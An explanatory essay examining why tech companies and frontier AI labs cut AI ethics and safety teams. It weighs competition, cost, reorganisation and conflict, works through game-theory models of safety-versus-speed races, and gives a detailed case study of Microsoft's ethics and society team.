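# Competition among frontier AI labs and the cutting of AI ethics and safety teams

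## What ethics and safety teams do, and why companies might cut them

Since 2020, large technology firms and frontier AI labs have laid off, dissolved or moved teams whose job was to find and reduce the harms of AI products. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known cuts happened at Microsoft, Twitter, the streaming platform Twitch, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Critics attribute the cuts to race dynamics, meaning the pressure on each lab to move faster and be less cautious because it expects rivals to do so. The companies mostly cite cost, reorganisation or a decision to move the work into product teams.

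A single cut can have more than one of these causes. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the teams did and how much power they had, because losing a team that could only write memos differs from losing one that could delay a launch.

### Three kinds of team

An ethics team, which many companies call a responsible AI team, looks for ways AI products could harm users and society, such as through bias, privacy loss or misuse, and advises on fixes. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who did this work at eight technology companies for their paper *Minimum Viable Ethics*. One engineer's team measured how well a model served hundreds of subgroups of users, then looked for summary figures that people could understand quickly. Others spent their time finding out which models their company was running and who owned them, which was hard when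 the original developers had left.

A safety team studies and reduces severe risks from advanced models, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Most of these teams are in frontier labs. They test what a model can do before release and research how to keep more capable successors under control. The lab includes their results in the system card, a report it publishes with a model on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The results also matter for the lab's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

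Content moderation, or "trust and safety", is an older and far larger field. These teams write the rules on what users may post, covering hate speech, misinformation and other abuse, and enforce them by removing posts or suspending accounts. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) traces the term "trust and safety" back to at least 1999, with eBay among its early users, and cites a professional association's estimate of more than 100,000 such workers worldwide. Meta alone reports 40,000 people in "safety and security", while the ethics team it dissolved in 2022 had about 20.

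That difference in scale is easy to miss because news reports and companies both group these kinds of work together. Duffy's 2023 CNN report on the cuts, *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, describes layoffs at Twitch that hit responsible AI staff and other trust and safety staff at once. Some people with "trust and safety" in their job titles do work on AI ethics, so Ahlawat and colleagues recruited people with job titles from several teams.

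### Advice, testing, review and veto

Most ethics teams have an advisory role. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and found that power lay with product managers, who controlled the time and the budget. The ethics workers generally had no authority to order a change before a launch, so they had to persuade others to make it. One said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

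Testing gives a team facts but no power to act on them. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues got a fairness measure built into the company's standard testing platform, where every engineer would see it, but found that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Another interviewee recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

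Some companies go further and require a review before release. These reviews often began as voluntary, with ethics staff chasing product teams to take part, and became compulsory once senior leaders backed them. Named reviewers then approve each stage, and the product team must make any essential changes before release. Of the practices described in the interviews, these reviews come closest to a check on releases, but they are a weak one. For example, the person with three months and no say worked at a company that had well-defined guidelines and a release procedure.

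Outright vetoes are rare, and the closest thing to one usually belongs to lawyers. One interviewee said that a single lawyer can override any executive disagreement by calling a fix a legal requirement. An ethics team can also gain unusual control for a while after a public scandal. Otherwise, the product side makes the final decision. In one dispute over a generative AI product (one that produces text or images on request), the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team accepted restrictions elsewhere in the system but kept the disputed feature because it would sell.

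Both studies rely mainly on ethics workers' accounts, which give one side of the conflicts they describe. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined to talk, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The later study covered enterprise and social media firms, so its findings apply to frontier labs' safety teams only by analogy. On paper, those safety teams have more power, because a test result can trigger a safeguard that the lab has publicly promised. But the lab writes its own framework and can change it, and its leadership normally decides whether to release a model.

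### Layoff, dissolution, reassignment

A "cut" can be a layoff, in which people lose their jobs, a dissolution, in which a team ceases to exist, or a reassignment, in which people or a whole team move elsewhere in the firm. These can happen together or separately. Microsoft's closure of its ethics and society team in 2023 combined all three. Meta told Bove (2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*) that when it dissolved its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, most of the members stayed at the company and went to work with product teams.

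A count of lost jobs will therefore miss some of the damage. Ethics workers without formal authority rely on people they know to get things done, and a reorganisation breaks those ties even if everyone keeps their job. An intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. News that a team has been dissolved can also overstate the loss, because its members may be doing the same work elsewhere in the company.

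### The build-up and the layoffs

Companies had built most of these teams only a few years earlier. After the 2016 US presidential election, Duffy writes, platforms under scrutiny for their effects on elections and society hired specialists in misinformation and extremism, and some formed ethical AI teams. *Real or artificial?* (O'Brien and Lerman, 2019) reported that sceptics already saw the new commitments as window dressing. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless describes large technology companies as continuing to put more time and resources into responsible AI.

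OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success drew rivals into the market, including Google with Bard and Anthropic with Claude. Around the same time, the technology industry was laying off more staff than it had in years. Layoffs.fyi, an online tracker, counted 164,969 technology workers laid off in 2022 and 262,682 in 2023, according to IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025). These figures are approximate because the tracker compiles them from press reports and company announcements.

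The layoffs started half a year before ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2023), using the same tracker, puts the total for the first quarter of 2022 below 10,000, with a near doubling in May and growth for the rest of the year. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and Twitter cut its ethical AI team at the start of November, so the chatbot race that followed ChatGPT cannot have caused either cut, though some earlier rivalry might have.

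On 29 March 2023 the Financial Times surveyed ethics cuts at Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter. The Italian site Creatori di Futuro reposted the text as *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*. The newspaper reported that the cuts affected dozens of responsible AI staff, among tens of thousands of job losses across the industry. Microsoft said its ethics cut affected fewer than 10 roles. Google would not give a number, and a spokesperson told Bove that the claims were "inaccurate" and that the company was still investing in these teams.

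Dozens of job losses is not a reassuringly low number by itself, because the teams were tiny and a handful of departures could end a function altogether. The survey also doesn't show that companies singled out ethics staff. It doesn't include how many the companies employed beforehand, so nobody can work out whether they lost their jobs at a higher rate than their colleagues.

### Four explanations and how to test them

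One explanation is that a company competing with rivals cuts the team because the team slows it down. Plenty of outsiders believed this in 2023. Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, told Duffy that the companies were in a very tight race and "probably don't want teams slowing them down". West was inferring their motives from the outside, and he hedged with "probably". Much better evidence would be a recording or document from before the cut in which an executive ties the team's fate to release dates, or proof that the team had asked for a delay shortly before it was cut. It would count against the explanation if the company cut the team when it had no competing product to ship, or if the firms racing hardest were adding such staff. OpenAI may have been adding them in early 2023. Lev-Ram (2023) noticed that it was missing from the layoff tracker, and its spokesperson said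 that it was expanding its alignment, policy and trust and safety teams.

Competition can also make a company less careful even if it keeps its ethics and safety teams. Several people interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said their companies were rushing generative AI into products without matching investment in ethics work, and some known problems went unfixed at release. But a race does not always reduce spending on safety, even in the formal models that economists and others have built.

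Companies may cut ethics teams as part of general cost-cutting. These teams bring in no revenue that anyone can point to, and the harms they prevent are hard to show in a quarterly report. Companies expected the spending to improve their reputations, but Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, suggested to Duffy that chief executives had begun to doubt this because the criticism continued however much they spent. If cost is the reason, the ethics team should shrink at the same time as other teams without revenue, and by roughly the same proportion. If the company closed only the ethics team and kept comparable support staff, cost is a poor explanation. Cost-cutting can also overlap with competition over AI, since a company may save money in one area to spend it on AI in another, so what it did with the savings matters as much as the cut.

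Companies often say they are moving ethics work into product teams, and there is a respectable case for doing so. Ethics staff who sit with a product team hear about plans early, whereas workers in both interview studies complained of being called in at the end, when only patches were possible. The case against is that an embedded reviewer may report to the manager whose launch the review would delay. The best test is to ask who now does each of the old team's tasks, and with what authority. According to the Financial Times's source, Twitch made every team working on AI products accountable for bias when it cut its ethics team. That could be a real transfer, or it could mean that nobody in particular has the job. In a clearer case, Meta disbanded a team that was building a tool for outside fact-checkers to comment on misleading articles, according to AdExchanger's *Big Tech’s Cost-Cutting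 Slashes AI Ethics, Trust And Safety* (2023). Unless someone else took over the tool, that work ended when the team was disbanded.

A company might cut its ethics team because of conflict with management, a new owner or a change in politics. Part of the team's job is to say "no" or "slow down", which can irritate managers, and Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* adds that a written warning about a risk can surface later in a lawsuit. A quarrel on record before the departures would suggest conflict was the cause, especially if the critics left and the company then refilled their posts. The effect of a new owner is easier to see from the timing. Elon Musk had run Twitter for less than a week when the company cut its ethical AI team, whose members had expected it and rushed to publish their research. A change of company policy around a change of government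 would point to politics. Blackwell describes how Meta ended third-party fact-checking in January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and announced that it would move trust and safety teams from California to Texas.

One company's cuts may also make it easier for others to cut, for reasons mostly unrelated to speed. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, told Duffy that Twitter had "provided cover" for the others by moving first. But an adviser on responsible AI told VentureBeat that her clients had seen the reaction to Twitter's cut and decided to strengthen their own teams. Both based their views on the companies they happened to follow.

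Evidence of why a company cut a team varies in strength. The company's stated reason is worth recording, but the company chose it, usually with lawyers and investors in mind. Former employees know more, but anger may bias their accounts. Timing alone is weak evidence for cuts in 2022 and 2023, because almost all of them fell close to both a wave of layoffs and a burst of AI launches. Stronger evidence includes what people said and wrote before they knew outsiders would read it, and, when outsiders can find this out, who stayed and which tasks no longer have an owner.

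Cuts are also much more likely to make the news than new hires. Heinz and Swinnen's *Media Bias in Economic News* examined a leading German newspaper's coverage of companies from 2000 to 2008 and found more than ten times as many articles on job losses as on job creation, in years when unemployment fell. Norges Bank's *Do economic news outlets prefer bad news?* disputes a general negativity bias, based on nearly 40 years of American newspapers, but it concerns unemployment across the whole economy. The German study looks at announcements by individual firms, which is much closer to the case of an ethics team. Microsoft told CNN in 2023 that it had set up new responsible AI teams which had "grown significantly", but hardly any news stories covered them.

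## How a race can reduce spending on safety, and when it does not

The argument that a race makes AI developers careless is older than any of the cuts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned it into a mathematical model nine years before ChatGPT, and economists still build on that model. It is simple enough to work through by hand, which is useful because whether a race leads developers to cut back on safety depends on a few quantities that rarely come up in arguments about the layoffs.

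### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so any given increase in safety slows every team by the same amount. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

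Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when μ is large, so the most capable team usually wins anyway and skimping on safety gains little.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

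s = μ/(en), with a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(en).

If μ is at least the product en, every team chooses total safety. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own. With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams face 80%. If enmity falls to a half, two teams run no risk, but five still run a 60% risk.

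Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows anything about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk is 42%. The leader then sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes the most risk when a rival is close behind.

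There are two exceptions. Full information can be safer than private information when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little. Extra teams reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

The model covers a single race in which each team moves once. Teams can't watch each other, make promises or retaliate, and a disaster hurts all of them equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. The assumption of equal harm fits a loss of control over an advanced model much better than a biased hiring tool, which mainly hurts job applicants and the company that sold it.

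### Two labs, careful or fast

An example with invented numbers shows when a lab no longer benefits from racing. Two labs each choose to be careful or fast, and the winner gets a prize of 100. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A fast lab has an 80% chance of beating a careful one. The probability of disaster is 2% if a careful lab wins and 10% if a fast one does. Each lab loses L in a disaster, whichever lab caused it.

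Let L be 200. If both labs are careful, each can expect 50 − 0.02 × 200 = 46. If both are fast, each can expect 50 − 0.10 × 200 = 30. If only one is fast, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, so each lab's expected loss from disaster is 0.084 × 200 = 16.8. The fast lab can then expect 80 − 16.8 = 63.2, and the careful one 20 − 16.8 = 3.2.

| A lab's expected payoff (L = 200) | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
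|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 46 | 3.2 |
| Lab is fast | 63.2 | 30 |

A lab does better by going fast whether its rival is careful (63.2 instead of 46) or fast (30 instead of 3.2). So both labs go fast and get 30 each, although they would get 46 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Going fast stops being a lab's better choice only when its loss from a disaster, L, is large. It adds 30 to the lab's expected winnings whether the rival is careful or fast. Against a careful rival, it also raises the chance of disaster from 2% to 8.4%, so being careful becomes the better choice once 0.064L exceeds 30, when L is about 469. Against a fast rival, the chance rises only from 8.4% to 10%, so going fast remains the better choice until 0.016L exceeds 30, when L is 1,875.

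Whatever its rival does, a lab does best to go fast if L is below 469 and to be careful if L is above 1,875. Between those values, each lab does best to copy the other, so both-careful and both-fast are each stable, and the outcome depends on what each lab expects the other to do. If L is 1,000, two fast labs can expect to lose 50 each, while two careful ones can expect to gain 30 each. But a fast lab that slows down alone can expect to lose 64, so a race can continue even when each lab would lose ten times the prize in a disaster.

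Lab leaders have described their own position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as answering "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These answers don't show how large the two men think L is, because a lab facing an L of 200 would also prefer that everyone slow down, but would then break the agreement.

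### Changing the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would get labs out of this trap. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They let p be a lab's estimate of the probability that its rival will be careful. Write a for the payoff when both are careful, b for being careful alone, c for being fast alone and d for both being fast. A lab should be careful if

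p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Raising p, a or b helps, as does lowering c or d. In the worked example, when L is 600, a lab must be at least 71% confident that its rival will be careful before being careful is its own better choice. When L is 1,000, it needs only 29% confidence. When L is 200, even complete confidence isn't enough, because a lab does better by cheating a careful rival. Meetings and joint statements can't fix a race like that unless something also changes the payoffs.

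Liability makes the lab that causes a disaster pay for it. If L fell only on that lab, being careful would be the best choice whenever L was above about 652, instead of 1,875. But a company can't pay more than it has, so Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to the largest disasters. It is also hard to hold one company responsible for a diffuse harm, such as people losing trust in what they read online.

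Reputation encourages safety only if customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Passengers can't inspect aviation software, and neural networks are harder to judge, sometimes even for the people who built them. Regulators can ban the faster, less safe option or fine companies for taking it, but they lack information too, and a company can move to another country. Still, the law and the market already make drug companies pay for dangerous products, and Askell and colleagues think this best explains why those companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early.

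Labs can cooperate by keeping to a minimum standard of care while they compete on everything else. Cooperation is also easier in practice than in a single-move game, because labs deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating or build trust in small steps. Askell and colleagues recommend joint safety research, more openness to outside checks, and rewards for good conduct, such as early access to new computing hardware.

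Self-regulation has had mixed results in other industries. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator can back it with sanctions. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on whether these work in the long term.

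### Speed, secrecy and the number of labs

In recent models, labs can watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge grows at a steady, slower rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. As in the worked example, there are three zones. The firms race when risk is low and hold back when it is high, and in between either outcome can last. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster or the firms are more patient.

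Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide what it has built until release can gain a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar result for firms that can permanently stop developing. Both stop by a predictable point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but they may race until disaster if they find out too slowly. When trust is moderate, however, finding out sooner can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

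The effect of information about a rival depends on what a lab learns. Information was dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* because a lab that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. But if a lab learns that its rival has slowed down, it can slow down too without losing ground. Publishing safety practices and release decisions is therefore likely to do more good than publishing benchmark scores.

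*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that players may race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe, because everyone shares the loss. That would remove the upper threshold of 1,875. In the worked example, this could happen if a careful lab's AI were just as likely to cause a disaster as a fast lab's. L would then cancel out of every comparison, and going fast would always be the better choice. So fear of disaster protects a safety team only if the lab's leaders believe that the team's work makes disaster less likely.

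Having more labs in a race can also reduce the share of resources spent on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, firms put a larger share into speed when there are more of them. Above a certain market size, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains, in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm outside the race would suffer the disaster anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Anthropic also argues for staying ahead on the grounds that a careful lab in the lead makes the race itself safer.

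In the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Common rules can also serve the firms' own interests, so a lab that calls for regulation while spending billions on development isn't necessarily hypocritical. When there are few competitors, more money per firm can improve safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets labs choose only how much of their computing power goes into building more capable models, not how much effort they put into safety. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months. The probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the rule. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI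 Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements.

Still, the comparison is useful for judging staff cuts. In Gan's model no lab cuts its safety research, but the race is dangerous because it leaves less time for that research to produce results. Requiring every lab to raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. If something like this is right, a lab could expand its safety team every year and still become more dangerous. Gan also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. For a similar reason, he expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. It provides for audits but doesn't limit speed.

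### When competition helps

All of these models assume that being first is valuable, but Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. The worked example is very sensitive to this assumption. If a fast lab beat a careful one only 56% of the time, instead of 80%, being careful would be the best choice in every case, even with L at 200.

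Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can even make firms too slow to release products. In their model, two firms can each release a product now or test it privately first. Releasing early gains a firm market share, but it also shows the rival whether products of this kind are safe, so the rival may prefer to wait and let someone else take the risk. As the probability of an unsafe product rises, the firms go from releasing too early to holding back more than is best for their joint profits. When that probability is high enough, both test first, as they would if they coordinated. In some cases, each firm would be willing to wait but rushes because it expects the other to rush, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out.

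Safety can also help sales. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. An agency whose chatbot gives bad advice less often has lower costs and takes customers from the others. Competition therefore leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits. But the supplier may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit.

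That is only partly reassuring, because frontier labs are the suppliers here. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers problems such as toxic output and unqualified advice, so his result applies more to the work of ethics teams than of safety teams. In the worked example with L at 200, a careful winner would have to earn about 35% more than a fast one before it became stable for both labs to be careful, and it would still be stable for both to be fast.

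### Labs as single actors, and talk of a race

The models give each lab a single set of preferences, and most assume it cares only about profit. Askell and colleagues call the profit assumption an abstraction, since the people who run and staff these companies also care about the effects of their products. They think other motives will mostly favour caution, so a model of pure profit-seeking shows something close to the worst case.

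A model with one decision-maker per lab cannot represent conflicts within the lab. A product manager who controls the ethics budget and whose promotion depends on a launch may care a great deal about the prize and hardly at all about L, even if the chief executive worries about L. Such a lab could move fast against its own interests, with or without a rival. Employees can also push the lab to slow down by protesting or leaving. Disputes like these came before some of the best-known departures.

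Talk of a race may also help to create one. Askell and colleagues warn that hostile rhetoric can be self-fulfilling, as can treating companies as pure profit-seekers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the race framing for the United States and China, which is a different contest from the one between American labs.

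The harm the rhetoric does depends on the zone. In the middle zone of the worked example, if a lab hears that its rivals will stop at nothing, it lowers its estimate of p, and going fast becomes the sensible choice. Rhetoric alone could move the labs from the good outcome to the bad one. Below 469, it makes no difference because the labs would race anyway.

### What the models imply for staffing

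None of these models includes a safety team. Their variables are a level of precaution, a division of resources, a speed or a release date, and headcount is a poor proxy for any of them. Using the models to predict who will lose their job therefore takes some interpretation.

If the race argument is right, we should expect labs to first cut work that delays a release. Reviewers who can hold up a launch would be at risk, while researchers who make a model more reliable would be fairly secure because their work also improves the product. Teams that deal with harms to outsiders would lose out to teams that protect paying customers. Cuts would also come when a rival is close or has just pulled ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, is consistent with this, though its main findings were exploratory. Firms would also tend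 to make cuts at the same time, because one lab's haste gives the others a reason to hurry.

The models don't show which zone real labs are in. That depends on how bad the leaders think a disaster would be for them, how much they think caution would slow them down, and how far they trust their rivals, none of which outsiders can observe directly. In the middle zone, labs with identical payoffs could either build up their safety teams or make deep cuts to them, so seeing a lab hire or fire safety staff during a race isn't enough to refute or confirm the theory.

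Competition also explains some of the cuts poorly. Most ethics teams were tiny and could only advise. Closing one frees almost no money for building models, and it saves time only if product teams had been waiting for its advice.

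## Microsoft: the ethics and society team, 2020 to 2023

Microsoft's closure of its ethics and society team is the best documented of the cuts. The technology newsletter Platformer obtained audio of an executive explaining the team's reorganisation to its members about five months before the closure. Microsoft later published its own account. The two accounts agree on most events but differ on the reasons for them.

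### Turning principles into designs

Microsoft formally adopted six AI principles in 2018, including fairness, transparency and accountability, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. By 2019 it had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules on AI. Product teams often couldn't tell what the principles meant for their products. A former employee told Platformer that the ethics and society team showed people how to apply the principles and wrote rules in areas that had none.

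The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers developing an AI product imagined and discussed the harms it could cause. The team published the game as part of a larger "responsible innovation toolkit". It later worked on the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products.

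### The Image Creator memo

One of those products was Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. The team tested it in 2022 and wrote in a memo that typing an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or sculpture, produced images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works".

The team presented this mainly as a danger to Microsoft's brand, because artists would complain and the public would side with them. One of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed made her case to engineers in a similar way. But the team also raised plainly ethical objections in the memo. Few artists had likely agreed to have an AI trained on their work. OpenAI had also just given users full ownership of the images they made, which the team called "ethically suspect" when an image reproduced someone else's work.

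The team proposed several fixes, including blocking prompts that named living artists and building a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name. The block would have been fairly simple to add, although users could still have described a style without naming anyone. The marketplace would have been a new business, and it seems very unlikely that any company would delay a launch to build one.

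Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea and launched the tool in a few test countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes. Platformer doesn't report what Microsoft changed, so its readers can't judge whether the changes dealt with the problem.

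In February 2023 Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, alleging that the company had trained it on more than 12 million Getty pictures without permission.

Microsoft now has its own image models, one of which runs in Bing Image Creator. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks the developers identified for these models. The list doesn't include imitation of living artists, though the company may handle that elsewhere as a legal matter.

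The closure didn't cause any of this, because the team wrote its memo months before Microsoft shut the team down, and probably before the reorganisation too. The team found a real problem in time and proposed an easy partial remedy, but had no power to require it.

### From about 30 people to seven

In October 2022 Microsoft reduced the team to about seven people in a reorganisation, transferring most of its members to other parts of the company. *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), written by Natasha Crampton of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, explains that the company moved former members into user research and design teams. Those who stayed told Platformer that they struggled to carry out their plans with so few people.

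On 6 March 2023 the remaining members joined a video call described in the invitation as a "business critical update". John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, told them that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The decision affected seven people, according to Crampton's post.

The team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, and most kept a job at Microsoft, so retellings that say the company laid off 30 ethicists are wrong. The number transferred in October is uncertain because Platformer doesn't give the team's size just before the reorganisation. Some retellings also wrongly date the closure to January 2023, a date that probably comes from the company's wider layoffs. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, Microsoft announced in January that it would cut about 10,000 jobs, roughly 5% of its workforce, by March.

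### Speed or structure

In a meeting after the October reorganisation, Montgomery said that pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high". He said they wanted OpenAI's newest models, and the ones that would follow, in "customers hands at a very high speed", and that much of the team would move elsewhere because of that pressure.

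One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always cared about how Microsoft affected society and that the negative effects were significant. Montgomery replied that he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same".

Montgomery's remarks are unusually good evidence for the race explanation because he made them to his own staff, months before the closure, and linked the team's fate to the speed of releases. The meeting also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Microsoft's leaders were in a hurry even before the chatbot boom.

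Still, the recording explains the October transfers better than the March closure. When staff asked about the team's future, Montgomery said it was "evolving" and that more of its work would go to the product teams. In the passages Platformer quotes, he doesn't complain that the team had delayed anything. Perhaps the leadership wanted fewer people saying "slow down", or it may have wanted experienced engineers and designers inside the teams building the products. The rush to release products would be the cause either way, but in the second case some of the ethics work could have continued under new managers.

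Montgomery didn't name a rival in those passages. Employees made the link to competition, saying that leaders lost interest in long-term thinking as they tried to ship AI tools faster than other companies. When Microsoft relaunched Bing with AI, it told investors that every percentage point of search market share it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that the company's growing investment in responsible AI had sometimes meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective". Crampton's post says that no single team or discipline could have met the company's goals, and that Microsoft had therefore placed responsible AI staff throughout the company, as it had done for privacy, security and accessibility.

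That is a serious argument, and Microsoft had been building such a network for years. It also doesn't contradict Montgomery, since a company can believe that ethics specialists do more good inside product teams and still move them at a particular moment because it is in a hurry. But the public explanations leave out the reason Montgomery gave his staff in private, and I would trust that reason more.

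Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that she had visited Microsoft several years earlier and found ethical principles embedded across the company. But she thought the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without a central team.

Cost alone is a weak explanation for the closure. Even if each of the seven people had cost $500,000 a year, closing the team would have saved only $3.5 million a year, and Microsoft had by then invested $11 billion in OpenAI.

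It is harder to say whether the layoffs singled out ethics staff. Microsoft cut about 5% of its jobs overall but closed the seven-person team entirely. However, Crampton wrote in May 2023 that 129 people still worked on responsible AI full time. If those seven were the only full-time responsible AI staff to lose their jobs, Microsoft cut 7 of 136 such jobs, also about 5%. The layoffs may therefore have affected responsible AI no more than other work, even though they ended the team that specialised in design.

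### What Microsoft kept

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and Aether, an internal committee on responsible AI. It also had a written Responsible AI Standard, the second version of which it had published in 2022. In May 2023, Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI. Of these, 129 did so full time, and the rest did so as a core part of a broader job.

By the end of 2023, more than 400 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). More than half of them did so full time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). If Microsoft counted the same way both times, the full-time staff grew from 129 to more than 200 within about a year of the ethics and society team's closure. The additions included both new hires and existing employees who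 were given new duties.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, questioned how significant the total was. Its *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) treats the 400 as roughly 300 full-time jobs and compares them with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023. On those figures, about 4% of the company's AI workforce worked on responsible AI. Both numbers are rough, and there is no accepted standard for what the share should be.

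The 400 is also the latest headcount that Microsoft has featured prominently. The key takeaways of its 2025 and 2026 reports include no such figure. In the 2026 report, published in September, Microsoft instead counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", such as systems that could affect someone's legal status or access to healthcare. Those numbers show that the reviews have a wide reach, but not how often a reviewer delayed a product or forced a change.

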